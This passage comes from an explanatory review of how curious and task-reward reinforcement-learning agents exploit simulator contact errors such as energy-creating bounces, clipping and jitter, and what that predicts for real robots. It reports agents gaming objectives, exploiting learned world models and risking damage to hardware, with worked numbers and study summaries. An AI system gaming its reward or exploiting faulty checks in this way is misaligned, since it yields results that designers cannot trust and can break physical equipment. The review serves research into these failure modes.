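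### Errors that remain in current engines

Few robot simulators would produce the 20 m launch in this way. MuJoCo doesn't offer explicit Euler, and its documentation describes the method only for teaching purposes. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer* lists semi-implicit Euler as that engine's default. Newton's MuJoCo-based solver defaults to a variant that also treats damping forces implicitly, estimating them at the end of the step. Some simulators still offer explicit Euler. *Mechanical Models II*, part of the manual for ArtiSynth, a simulator of mechanical and biological systems, lists it as an available integrator but warns that it is unstable for stiff systems.

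Semi-implicit Euler also has a stability limit. MuJoCo's documentation gives it as roughly Δt = 2/ω for the fastest vibration in the model. For the original floor that is 20 ms, so a 10 ms step is safe. For a floor ten times stiffer, the limit is about 6 ms. At a 10 ms step, that floor would push a body 5 cm inside it with 5,000 newtons for the whole step, and the body would leave at 45 m/s, fast enough to rise 100 m. Engines avoid this with damping, contact solvers and safeguards. MuJoCo's newest integrator treats contact springs implicitly, which keeps them stable at any time step but adds damping that makes some bounces too weak.

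Penetration is harder to get rid of. According to *Contact Models in Robotics*, an engine that advances in fixed steps can't avoid it without repeatedly projecting the bodies back out of each other. That requires more collision detection, which takes a lot of computation. More refined integration methods don't solve the problem either, because they are more accurate for smooth motion but lose that advantage when forces change suddenly at an impact.

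When a simulated hand holds an object, overlap can come from the length of the time step, the softness of the contact or a solver that stops early. No work in Abuelsamen's survey measures which of these causes the most overlap. Overlap from the time step can be avoided, at least in principle. The Dojo engine enforces the no-overlap rule on the positions at the end of the step. It kept the feet of a dropped humanoid above the floor at every step length its developers tried, while in MuJoCo the feet sank in by tens of millimetres.

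Contact errors also depend on user settings. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) describes a faster contact method and a test in which piles of 5 cm cubes, spheres and other simple shapes fell onto a flat box for 1,000 steps. Penetration depth varied with the user's stiffness and damping settings, and the new engine matched or beat MuJoCo's GPU version only with appropriate tuning. In Isaac Lab's *PhysX Configuration*, the example settings for contact-rich manipulation leave off continuous collision detection, which checks for surfaces that a fast body crosses between two steps.

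An overlap between bodies adds little energy if the engine separates them slowly. The Unity game engine limits this speed with the setting *Physics.defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity*. According to its documentation, a very large value can cause instability, and a very small one may leave the bodies stuck together. A limit of 5 m/s, the value in the documentation's code example, would still allow an overlap to throw a body 1.3 m into the air.

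Energy can also appear without any contact. MuJoCo's documentation describes a complicated pendulum that diverges quickly under two of the simulator's single-step methods but conserves energy well under a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the forces four times per step. *Humanoid hand explodes on collision*, a user's report on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes a failure in Isaac Sim that occurred without an agent looking for an exploit. Whenever a simulated humanoid fell on its hands, the fingers began to jerk, built up force and shot the whole robot into the air. The first reply blamed the many simultaneous finger contacts, but the fingers still glitched after the user switched off the hand's collisions. The second reply blamed the joints, whose limits and stiff springs are also constraints that the solver has to satisfy.

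### What the launch is worth to novelty search

Suppose the behaviour descriptor is the peak height of the body after its bounce, the search compares each behaviour with its three nearest neighbours, and the archive holds ordinary bounces of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.3 m. The launch to 20.4 m scores

novelty = (19.1 + 19.3 + 19.6)/3 ≈ 19.3

Among the bounces that real physics allows from this fall, the most novel one left is a landing with no rebound, which scores (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3, or 0.5. The launch therefore scores nearly 40 times as much as the best physically possible alternative. An evolutionary search that only ranks its candidates would not use the size of that lead, but it would still rank the launch first.

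Once the archive holds three launches to 20.4 m, a fourth to the same height scores zero. But a launch to 30 m would then score 9.6, still far more than any real bounce. Gravity and the energy of the fall normally keep outcomes within a narrow range, which the search can fill. The contact error allows a much larger range, and novelty search will spread through as much of it as the error makes reachable.

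How fast the score falls also depends on which individuals enter the archive. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) notes that some versions of the method add the most novel individuals, while others add individuals at random. With random addition, a rare launch may stay out of the archive for some time and keep much of its score.

A different descriptor could greatly reduce the novelty reward for the launch. If the designer caps the recorded height at 2 m, the launch counts as a 2 m bounce and scores (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.2)/3, or about 0.93. That is still the highest available score, but once three launches are in the archive, further launches score zero, because even a launch to 30 m is recorded as 2 m. The cap would also record real throws of 2 m and 3 m as the same height.

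A coarse descriptor can fail to distinguish the launch from an ordinary bounce. If it only records whether the body rose above 1 m, the launch gets the same value as a bounce of 1.1 m. A descriptor based on where the body comes to rest also misses the launch if the body goes straight up and lands where it started. But a body launched at 20 m/s and 45 degrees would land about 40 m away, and the same descriptor would make this the most novel behaviour in the archive.

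An exploit can remain in the results even when it is hidden from the novelty score. MAP-Elites keeps the highest-quality behaviour in each cell. If quality means low motor effort, a launch may well replace an ordinary bounce in the same cell, because the simulator, rather than the motors, supplied most of the launch's energy. The collection would then contain a behaviour labelled "above 1 m" that no real robot could reproduce, and the behaviour's descriptor would not show this.

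### Ensemble disagreement and chaotic contact

When a curious agent uses ensemble disagreement, its reward is the variance among the predictions of several learned models, so it needs no archive. Suppose five models predict the peak height of the next bounce. For a familiar bounce, they might predict 1.2, 1.2, 1.25, 1.3 and 1.3 m, which gives a variance of 0.002 m². If only two of the models have trained on data that included launches, the predictions for an impact that looks as if it might cause one could be 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 12 and 20 m, which gives a variance of about 58 m². Rescaling the measurements would shrink this ratio, but errors that throw objects a long way still produce large disagreements while the models are learning to predict them.

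However, if none of the models has been trained on a launch and all five confidently predict 1.3 m, they barely disagree, so the reward is close to zero. The agent then has no incentive to try that impact, and its first launch is probably an accident.

Curiosity makes such accidents more likely, because ordinary contact is also hard to predict. A body in free flight follows a smooth curve that the models soon learn. At a surface, a small change in angle can decide whether the body sticks, slides or tips over, and models trained on different samples will place the boundaries between these outcomes at different angles. The reward therefore steers the agent towards contact. More contacts, at more unusual speeds and angles, give it more chances to trigger an error in the solver. This argument only gives a reason to expect the effect, and the simulation experiments provide direct measurements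 of how much curious agents throw and strike objects.

How long the agent keeps seeking out an error depends on the error. Most simulations are deterministic when the software and settings stay fixed, so if a launch follows every impact above a certain speed, the models can learn to predict it. After enough examples all five models predict 20 m, their disagreement vanishes, and the agent moves on. A prediction-error reward also fades as the launch becomes predictable, until the launch is worth no more to the agent than a box lying still.

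The bounce with a stiffness of 15,000 newtons per metre is much harder to learn. A 3 cm change in the starting height changed the rebound by 1.2 m, about 40 times as much. At that rate, an uncertainty of 1 mm at the start becomes about 4 cm after one bounce. That is most of the distance the body covers in one time step, so by the second rebound the uncertainty could span nearly the whole range of outcomes. Although the simulation is deterministic, its bounces could be almost as hard to predict as random ones for a model that receives slightly rounded measurements.

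Ensemble disagreement should eventually fade even here, as it does for truly random outcomes. But the models first need a great many examples of each kind of impact, and new kinds keep occurring in a complicated scene.

An agent may also stay curious about an impact that the simulator models correctly. Aljalbout and colleagues list chaos among the causes of the reality gap and point out that some real outcomes depend so sensitively on the starting conditions that even a perfect model couldn't reproduce them. A rolling die, for example, is hard to predict even on a real table. Neither reward formula distinguishes this natural unpredictability from shaking caused by errors in the contact solver.

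### The same error under a task reward

With a task reward, the launch earns reward only if it helps with the task. If the task is to get a box onto a mark on the table, a box that flies to the ceiling normally earns nothing, and the agent learns to avoid that impact. If the task is to get the box as high as possible, the launch scores 20.4 m, compared with 1.3 m for an ordinary bounce, and training will make the launch as frequent and powerful as it can. Unreliability only partly protects against this, because an attempt that produces the launch one time in ten and an ordinary bounce otherwise still averages 3.2 m.

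This suggests that a novelty-seeking agent has a reason to try almost any error that changes its descriptor or that its models fail to predict, and then to move on to another. A task-reward agent ignores most errors but keeps refining one that raises its reward for as long as training lasts. Dharna and colleagues call models trained by reinforcement learning "exceptionally prone" to gaming their objectives and breaking the constraints that developers intended. Their examples mostly concern agents with a definite objective, so they support the claim about task-reward agents better than the claim about novelty-seeking ones.

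Either kind of agent could have the higher exploit count, depending on whether the count is of uses or of distinct exploits. Ten thousand nearly identical launches in a finished jumping policy are one exploit used often. A novelty archive might contain a single example each of a launch, a box pushed through a wall and a finger stuck in the table. Someone who inspects only the final behaviour would see the repeated launches immediately but could easily miss the exploits in the archive.

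### Exploiting a learned simulator

Programmers write the rules of an engine such as MuJoCo, but an agent can also train inside a world model, a neural network that has learned from data to predict what happens next. In the classic example of what can go wrong, an agent that Ha and Schmidhuber trained inside a learned version of Doom in 2018 moved so that the monsters never fired. *RENEW* (2026), which aims to repair such models using preference judgements, describes the general pattern. The designer fits a model to recorded experience, and the agent practises on the model's predictions without new contact with the real system. The agent then finds transitions that the model gets wrong and that bring artificially high rewards.

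*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this failure an exact definition. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) can expect in reality, and Ĵ(π) the total that the model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

If a gentle push actually earns a reward of 8 and a slam earns 3, but the model predicts 7 and 9, an agent that trusts the model will slam. A model that predicts 1 and 0 has larger errors overall but ranks the two actions correctly, so the agent would choose the gentle push. The definition isn't specific to neural networks, so it also applies to a hand-written physics engine.

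The main result is that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Roughly, if the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, any model will reverse the order of at least one pair of policies unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or gives them all the same score. Earlier work had shown that, under mild conditions, a finite list of policies always permits a useful substitute reward function that reverses no pair. The 2026 paper gives a counterexample to the same guarantee for models.

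These theorems give limited cause for alarm, because they prove only that a reversed pair exists. The pair could be two very poor policies with nearly equal scores, which no sensible training run would end up choosing between. The theorems also assume a fixed reward, whereas a curiosity reward changes as the agent learns. Under the paper's practical remedy, one tolerates reversals below a chosen size and plans only within a horizon where the model is safe, because its errors have had less time to build up.

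*Dream-MPC* (2026) is consistent with this. It plans a short way ahead inside a learned model, carries out the first action, then plans again from the state it reached. When it swung up a two-link pendulum, its predicted rewards were close to the rewards it received, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper credits the short horizon and suggests that constant replanning may also help. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because a freely swinging pendulum has none of the sudden contacts where a learned model would be most likely to fail.

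All of this applies to an agent that maximises reward inside a model that stays fixed, or at least isn't corrected where the agent exploits it. A curious agent that acts in the real system changes its model by collecting new data. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a hard tap will send a box 20 m into the air. If the agent tries the tap, the box rises only a few centimetres, the prediction error is very large, and the next round of training corrects the model. The same inaccuracy would have misled a task-reward agent throughout its training, whereas the curious agent needs only one tap to correct it, although on a real robot that tap is a physical impact.

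When the reward is ensemble disagreement, this correction fails if all the models make the same mistake, because their predictions agree and the agent earns no reward for testing them. For example, five models trained on gentle pushes might all predict, with equal confidence, that a box will survive being slammed.

A curious agent in MuJoCo collects data from MuJoCo, so its learned model becomes more accurate about MuJoCo's behavior, including the launches. With more data it would learn to predict the 20 m bounce accurately, but it would need data from a real floor to learn that a real bounce reaches 1.3 m at most.

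## What a simulator exploit can predict about a physical robot

A robot that collects its data on a real floor never sees the 20 m bounce. The bounce may still tell us something about that robot, depending on what drew the agent to it in simulation. Anyone who treats simulator glitches as a warning about hardware needs four premises:

1. Novelty and curiosity rewards lead agents to glitches because the outcomes are new or hard to predict, whether or not the physics is false.
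2. Real contact also has outcomes that are new or hard to predict.
3. On a robot, reaching those outcomes often takes high speed, large forces or falling objects.
4. Nothing in the reward counts the damage.

Together, these claims imply that a curious robot will seek out hard contact and sometimes break things. The reward formulas support the claims about what attracts the agent and what the reward leaves out, and a rolling die shows that real contact can be unpredictable. The claim about force is weaker, because unpredictable contact can be gentle. For example, a dropped sheet of paper lands in a different place each time without damaging anything.

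The argument contains three predictions that need separate evidence. The first is that the exploit will fail on hardware, because real contact creates no energy. The second is that the agent will still be drawn to rare, unpredictable contact, which on hardware will lead to impacts, dropped objects and worn gears. The third is that breakage will be highly novel once, and will then limit or end what the agent can experience.

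Most of the famous stories can only help predict that an exploit will fail on a physical robot. Sims's swimmers twitched because twitching raised their speed in simulation. A real swimmer gets no such extra thrust from twitching, so an agent that kept learning from its task reward would stop doing it.

### The exploit fails, but the arm still moves

Two real bodies can't leave a collision with more kinetic energy than they had before it, unless stored energy is released or motors supply more. If an agent learned in simulation to launch a box by pressing it into the tabletop, and its finished policy is copied to a real arm and is no longer learning, the arm will press just as hard, but the table will push back and the box will stay where it is. The robot never encountered this result after the same movement in training, so its next commands could be almost anything. A robot can still push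 hard when a launch fails, and measured transfer rates don't capture this because they only count how often simulated behaviours succeed on real robots.

A prediction-error agent that keeps learning might even repeat the failed launch for a while. Its model still predicts that the box will fly, so the agent gets a large reward when the box stays still, until further training corrects the prediction.

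### How hard an impact is

A short calculation gives a sense of the forces. Suppose the end of an arm hits a surface at speed v, with an effective mass m (the mass that the arm presents at the point of contact, which depends on its pose). Treat the surface as an undamped spring of stiffness k and ignore any further push from the motors. The surface stops the arm when the spring has absorbed all of its kinetic energy:

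½·m·v² = ½·k·x², so F = k·x = v·√(m·k)

If a 5 kg mass hits a surface with a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre at 1 m/s, the peak force is √250,000, or 500 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50 kg person. The surface gives by 1 cm, and the force peaks after about 16 milliseconds.

Doubling the speed doubles the force. A surface 100 times stiffer raises the force from 500 to 5,000 newtons, while padding a tenth as stiff lowers it to about 160. Real arms flex and surfaces dent, which reduces the peak force, but motors that keep pushing increase it. Whether 500 newtons breaks anything depends on which part takes the load. In an ordinary rigid-body simulation no part can break, so the agent can deliver this blow thousands of times without learning that it could damage a real robot.

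### Danger competes with cheaper surprises

Video games give some evidence that curiosity can attract an agent to danger. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of linked rooms full of traps. They plotted the novelty reward over one episode and labelled its spikes. Eight of the labelled spikes came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy and four when it lost a life.

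Once the agents had collected all the points they could get reliably, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, walking between laser gates and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states may stay novel because they are hard to reach and so are rare in the agent's experience. A robot might similarly have little data on hard impacts, especially if each one stops the experiment.

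However, the same study shows that a curious agent can also get stuck on something harmless. In a comparison run, an agent rewarded for prediction errors ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so near a doorway the agent could never predict whether one more step would take it through. It could therefore keep earning reward without going near a skull.

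A robot's easiest source of surprise could be a flickering lamp or a swinging cable. This weakens the case for predicting that the robot will seek out impacts, at least when its reward is based on prediction error. But researchers who want useful exploration will try to filter out such distractions, and contact may then be the best remaining source of surprise.

### Launching, clipping, jitter and twitching

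The glitches don't all have the same physical counterpart. The table's middle column lists documented cases, and the right-hand column is inferred from the mechanics.

| Glitch | Documented in simulation | Expected on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Launching | Sims's jumpers | Hard impact, or an object that slips free and falls |
| Clipping | Ramps pushed through walls in hide-and-seek | Collision at full speed, or a stalled motor |
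| Jitter | Cheney's soft robots, the humanoid hand in Isaac Sim | Chatter in loose joints, with gradual wear |
| Fast twitching | Sims's swimmers | The same movement without the free thrust, with heat and wear |

A launch usually starts with a fast strike or a hard press. On a physical robot, the strike causes the impact calculated above, and the press can still throw an object. An arm pushing with 500 newtons on that same surface stores 2.5 joules in it, all supplied by the motors. If a 1 kg box slips out and takes all of that energy, it can rise about 25 cm before falling back onto the table or the floor.

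Clipping may be the most misleading glitch in simulation, because it can hide a collision entirely. If a simulated gripper skips through a thin sheet between time steps, a real gripper making the same motion would hit the sheet at full speed. If the simulated body instead pushes slowly through a wall, as the ramps may have done, a real wall would block the motion and stall the motor. A stalled motor does no mechanical work, so nearly all the electrical power it draws becomes heat.

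Jitter should mostly fade on hardware because real materials absorb vibration. But gears have some play in them, and a controller that corrects small errors too strongly can rattle a joint back and forth across that gap. The likely result is wear over many hours, which could easily go unnoticed in a short trial.

Twitching needs no contact, so the command carries over to the robot almost unchanged. A part that swings 1 cm to either side five times a second reverses its gears 36,000 times an hour and has a peak acceleration of about 10 m/s², which quadruples if the rate doubles. A curious agent would probably stop regular twitching quickly because it is easy to predict, but a frozen policy from simulation would continue.

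The forced-open gripper from the MAP-Elites experiment is the closest thing to a recorded link between the two columns, because the impact did not depend on unrealistic physics. Still, it happened in simulation, and only experiments on real robots can show how often such movements cause damage.

### Breakage is novel once

Breaking its gripper gives a novelty-seeking agent a new experience. Whether the agent has a reason to avoid this depends partly on how the method weighs future rewards.

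Novelty search scores each candidate by its own behaviour descriptor. If a candidate swings the arm into the table and snaps a finger, the damage spoils every later candidate's trials but doesn't lower the score of the one that caused it. An evolutionary search running on a single robot therefore has no built-in penalty for damaging the robot.

A reinforcement-learning agent can take future rewards into account. Suppose ordinary play earns a curiosity reward of 1 per step and the agent discounts each later step by a further factor of 0.99. Continuing to play indefinitely then has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. A guaranteed break that yields a reward of 20 once and nothing afterwards is therefore worse than continuing to play.

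The agent can still gain by taking a small risk of breaking the robot. If a hard strike earns an extra 2 and has a 1% chance of ending a future worth 100, the expected loss is only 1, so the agent should strike. It should make the same choice each time as long as the bonus lasts, but after 100 strikes there is a 63% chance that the robot has broken. Boredom makes the agent willing to accept greater risks. Once ordinary play earns only 0.1 per step, the agent's whole future is worth 10, so even a strike that is certain to break the robot is worthwhile if it earns 20.

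Curious agents sometimes avoid death. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments with prediction error as the only reward. They removed the signal that an episode had ended, so that death was "just another transition" to the agent. The agents still avoided dying in the games, because death sent them back to the beginning, which they could already predict well. In *Breakout*, for example, losing the last life restores the familiar full wall of bricks.

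That protection depends on the restart returning the agent to a familiar state, where it earns little curiosity reward. A robot with a bent finger doesn't return to a familiar state. The same pushes now have slightly different results, so its models are wrong again and its curiosity reward may rise for a while. A seized joint would narrow its experience much more than a bent finger. If a technician repairs the robot each time, breakage becomes something like a game over, but the reward doesn't include the technician's time or the spare parts.

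In the random-network study, Burda and colleagues compared agents whose future curiosity reward stopped at game over with agents whose reward carried on into the next game. The second kind explored more rooms. They argue that cutting off the reward can make an agent too cautious to try a difficult jump. Carrying the reward over makes sense when the next game always starts, but using the same setting on a robot would train the agent as if a broken arm would always be replaced.

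### Why the agent can't know in advance

Looking ahead helps only if the agent can predict the breakage. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an agent can always replay an Atari game it loses, but some real mistakes are irreversible. The agent would have to avoid those mistakes without any training examples, and current algorithms learn about bad states only by visiting them. Simulation doesn't supply these examples if simulated fingers never break.

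An agent may return to a catastrophic state even after experiencing it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) reports that deep Q-networks, a standard type of task-reward agent, kept returning to such states for as long as they continued to learn, even on toy problems. As an agent gets better at avoiding a catastrophe, examples of it make up an ever smaller share of the training data, and the network forgets what it learned from them. A physical robot that had to relearn this way would damage itself repeatedly, which would make it expensive to run.

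### The agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much stronger result about an idealised kind of agent. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value V is a weighted average of future rewards. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities,

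V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1 as time goes on

Here h is the history so far, V^π is the value of the agent's policy, and V* is the best value any policy could get from that point. An agent controlling a wrecked robot can also satisfy this condition, because no other policy could do better from there.

The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. Under its assumptions, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call losing this ability incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot that can still act in the world normally has some way of destroying itself.

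The proof works by showing that the agent must try everything. Suppose a robot regularly has the chance to slam its hand on the table but does so only ten times in its life. There is a computable world that matches everything it has seen, except that the eleventh slam brings maximal reward forever. An agent that never tries the eleventh slam would fail to approach the best value in that world. The same argument applies after any number of slams, so the agent must keep slamming without end. If each slam has at least a probability ε of destroying it, the chance of surviving N of them is at most

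(1 − ε)^N

For a 1% risk and 500 slams, that is about 0.7%.

A weaker version covers agents whose shortfall only has to vanish on average over time. For them, destruction either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

These are serious results, but they can't be used to estimate how often an actual robot will break. The agent needs unlimited time and has to do well in every computable world, however absurd. Practical curiosity methods lack the theorem's guarantee, so they may stop exploring long before they have tried everything. They may also break a robot's arm soon after they start, and the theorem doesn't help predict that either.

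The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses the best action given its prior beliefs, may decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that can take a safe reward of 0.5 or test an action that might start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time, or might never do so. At the start, testing has a value of 0.5875, more than the safe reward. After a failed test at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and another test has a value of at most 0.455, so the agent should stop testing. A robot's safety therefore depends heavily on what the agent believes about slamming before it first tries it.

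### Curiosity next to lava

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested the trade-off between exploring and surviving in a small grid world. The agent started in a corner and had to leave through a gap between walls and lava. Lava killed the agent, ending the episode, and patches of ice made it slip at random.

In the simpler experiment, the agent learned by counting what followed each action. Each version ran for 10,000 steps in five random rounds. An agent rewarded for information gain, the expected improvement in its model, discovered the most states but often risked death. It kept returning to the ice to learn how it randomly slipped there, and it slid into the lava.

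Another agent earned reward for empowerment, a measure of how much its actions determine what happens next. It never died, because it stayed in its starting state. An agent that earned the sum of the two rewards explored most of the world, learned to avoid the uncontrollable parts, and discovered more states per death.

The researchers then ran agents for a million steps with Dreamer, a method that learns a description of the world from images. The empowerment agent explored its starting room but still couldn't get through the gap, and combining rewards helped less.

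This supports the worry about curious robots, with some limits. An ideal information-gain reward should stop rewarding pure randomness, so the agent was fatally drawn to the ice partly because its learning was imperfect, though imperfect learning is realistic. The grid also put the unpredictable ice where a slip could kill the agent. This built in a link between surprise and danger, whereas the argument about robots has to establish that surprise is linked to force. The agent could also keep learning after each death because a new episode began, which a single broken robot can't do.

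### Real effects that nobody modelled

One objection is that a search on hardware can also find exploits. It can't exploit a false law of physics, but it can use real effects that the designer ignored.

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used evolutionary search to configure 100 logic cells on a reprogrammable chip, testing every candidate on the chip itself. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without a clock, although each cell reacted in a few billionths of a second. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, it appeared to work perfectly and used only 32 cells. Some of those cells had no connected path to the output, yet fixing their values made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suspected that they affected the rest of the circuit through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

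The circuit worked over the 10 °C range in which it evolved and became unreliable outside it. Moving it to another part of the same chip reduced its performance by about 7%. Another circuit from the same population came within 0.1% of perfect in the new place, and 100 more generations of evolution restored full performance. Retellings often describe the circuit as hopelessly tied to one piece of silicon, which overstates the problem a little.

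Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an experiment in which Layzell evolved circuits of ten transistors to oscillate at 25 kHz. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably because they worked as radios, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers. A few genuine oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench. When the researchers simulated a circuit with all the stray capacitance they expected it to have, it failed to oscillate. They argue that nobody could in practice simulate every effect such a search might use.

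These cases limit the prediction that exploits will fail on hardware. Exploits of the simulator's errors fail, but a search on a robot could exploit quirks of the physical setup, such as a wobble in the table or a sticky patch on one finger. Both experiments rewarded a task, so they don't show that novelty-seeking agents are especially likely to find such exploits. They also posed little physical danger. According to Thompson, no configuration of the cells could damage his chip, but a robot arm has no such guarantee.

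Searching for controllers on physical robots sometimes produces useful surprises. Lehman and colleagues describe how Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers on small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. Many of the robots spun their way there instead of steering. Spinning looked inefficient, but it was less affected by differences between the robots and less likely to leave them stuck in corners.

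A robot's measurements may be easier to exploit than its mechanics. Suppose a novelty search uses a camera to track the box, and an arm movement blocks the camera's view, causing the software to report that the box is 3 m away. The search will keep that movement because the descriptor has changed as much as if the box had really flown there.

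## Simulation experiments on throwing, contact and force

The damage a curious robot might do depends on how often and how roughly it touches things. Several groups have put simulated robots next to loose objects, given them curiosity rewards and recorded what happened. They measured the amount of contact fairly well but paid little attention to its force.

### Free play with blocks

In *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022) gave a simulated seven-joint arm four 5 cm blocks but set it no task. Its only reward was ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of five learned models. Each model was a graph neural network, which applies the same learned rules to every block.

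Their agent, CEE-US, plans ahead to find disagreement. Before each action, it samples 128 sequences of 30 actions, keeps the ten with the most predicted disagreement, and samples new sequences close to those. After three rounds, the arm carries out the first action of the plan. The agent acts about 25 times per simulated second, so it plans 1.2 seconds ahead, which is long enough to cover a shove and the tumble that follows.

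The agent began to move single blocks repeatedly after about 11 minutes of simulated play. After about 40 minutes it was picking blocks up, and after a little over an hour it was throwing and flipping them and often moving several at once. The run lasted about six and a half hours.

To compare rewards, the researchers measured the share of time steps in which one block moved, several blocks moved, a block flipped or a block was in the air. In the fairest comparison, they kept the planner and the type of model but replaced disagreement with random network distillation, which rewards states unlike those the agent has already visited. The arm moved and flipped blocks more under disagreement but kept them in the air more under random network distillation. The results are curves from three training runs per method, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

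According to the researchers, once graph networks have learned to predict the lifting of one block, they can predict it for any block. Their predictions about lifting then disagree less, and the agent turns to bringing blocks together, rolling them and flipping them. Random network distillation does not depend on what the models can predict. It still rewards holding a second block where the first has already been, because the state as a whole is new.

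This supports the idea that disagreement draws an agent towards unpredictable contact, not just towards new positions. A block held in a closed gripper moves with the gripper, whereas two colliding blocks can end up almost anywhere.

The researchers then used the learned models to plan for tasks that the agent had never practised. With four blocks and target squares just beyond the arm's reach, it threw 61% of the blocks into the right square. In a flipping task, it flipped 88% of the blocks. But it completed only 27% of three-block towers and 2% of four-block towers.

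### A reward for order

In *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023) tried to fix novelty-seeking agents' weakness at building. They report that novelty-seeking methods favor "chaotic" dynamics, in which a small change leads to a very different outcome, such as throwing, flipping and poking. They attribute this preference to models with limited learning capacity and to planning only a short way ahead.

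Their remedy is a second reward, for regular arrangements. For each pair of blocks, the software takes the horizontal offset in two directions and rounds it to steps of 5 cm. The reward is highest when the same offsets keep recurring:

r = sum over x of p(x) · log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of pairs with offset x. Three scattered blocks have three different offsets, so the reward is −log 3, or about −1.10. In an evenly spaced row, two of the three pairs have the same offset, so the reward is about −0.64. In a tower, every horizontal offset is zero, so the reward is 0, the maximum.

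The new experiments used six blocks and five training runs per method. The main version combined the regularity reward with disagreement, which had a weight of 0.1. Disagreement alone led to more flipping and less time with blocks off the ground than the main version did. Raising the weight on disagreement from 0.1 to 1 brought the flipping back. This makes the result more convincing, because the behaviour changed with the weight on disagreement.

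With regularity as its only objective, the arm would line up the blocks and then avoid touching them for the rest of the episode, since further contact could only spoil the row. It handled the blocks more early in training, because its inaccurate models predicted neat arrangements that its actions didn't produce. The failed attempts gave the models new data, and the mistaken plans became rarer.

The time in the air is a poor measure of throwing. It includes blocks in the gripper and blocks resting on other blocks, so an agent that builds towers gets a high score. Neither study counted throws separately. The claim that disagreement leads to throwing therefore rests on what the researchers saw during play and, indirectly, on how well each agent's models later handled a throwing task:

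| Later task | Disagreement | Disagreement and regularity | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of three | 40% | 75% | 7% |
| Two towers of two | 52% | 77% | 14% |
| Pyramid of five | 14% | 49% | 2% |
| Moving six blocks to targets | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Throwing four blocks | 49% | 32% | 42% |
| Flipping four blocks | 73% | 63% | 82% |

Adding regularity nearly doubled the success rate for building a tower of three and cut the success rate for throwing by about a third. The flipping results are much less clear. The margins of error are about ten percentage points, and the agent that used regularity alone succeeded 65% of the time even though it had flipped blocks far less during play. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest that it had flipped them one at a time, which may have made better training examples. Later success rates are therefore only a rough guide to how wild the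 play was.

A preference for order can make play less chaotic without making the agent useless at ordinary tasks, which is encouraging for robots. But the reward has no term for gentleness, and its disagreement term still gives the agent a reason to knock down a tower it has just built.

### Rewards for touch

Other researchers reward contact directly. Their designs differ in whether a harder contact earns more, which matters a great deal for a real robot.

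*Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation* (Vulin, Christen and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that earn a bonus based on contact force. The software adds up the force over an episode, and once the total passes a threshold, the agent earns the bonus at each step until the episode ends. The threshold was 10 newtons for pushing an object or picking it up, and 3 newtons for knocking a puck towards a distant target. The bonus had a weight of 0.25, against 0.75 for the task reward. Agents trained with this bonus and extra practice on episodes that included contact outperformed standard methods on all three tasks in MuJoCo.

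Pressing harder earns no extra bonus after the threshold, but there is a small incentive to be rough before it. A tap of 11 newtons passes the 10-newton threshold in one step, while a steady touch of 1 newton needs 11 steps and misses ten bonuses, worth 2.5 in total. Vulin and colleagues avoid a stronger incentive to be rough. They criticise an earlier method that learned mostly from episodes in which the object had the most energy, because it favours fast-moving objects whether or not speed helps with the task.

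Rajeswar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021), in *Touch-based Curiosity for Sparse-Reward Tasks*, rewarded surprise in the sense of touch. A network looked at a camera image and predicted the forces and torques on the two fingers of a simulated gripper. The agent earned the size of the error:

r = ‖predicted touch − measured touch‖

This reward can grow with the force of an impact. Suppose most touches with the gripper in a certain position measure 2 newtons, and the network has learned to predict that. A knock of 20 newtons then earns a reward of 18, while another touch of 2 newtons earns none. More training may not remove the error, because a single image shows where the gripper is but not how fast it is moving or how hard its motors are pushing. An agent could therefore keep earning reward by varying its force.

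In the experiments, however, touch prediction alone didn't lead to much interaction with objects, so the researchers added a reward for errors in predicting what the camera would show next. With both rewards, the fingers gathered near the object over a million training steps, and the object moved more often. The researchers also measured the object's movement separately, because an agent can earn a touch reward just by leaning on something.

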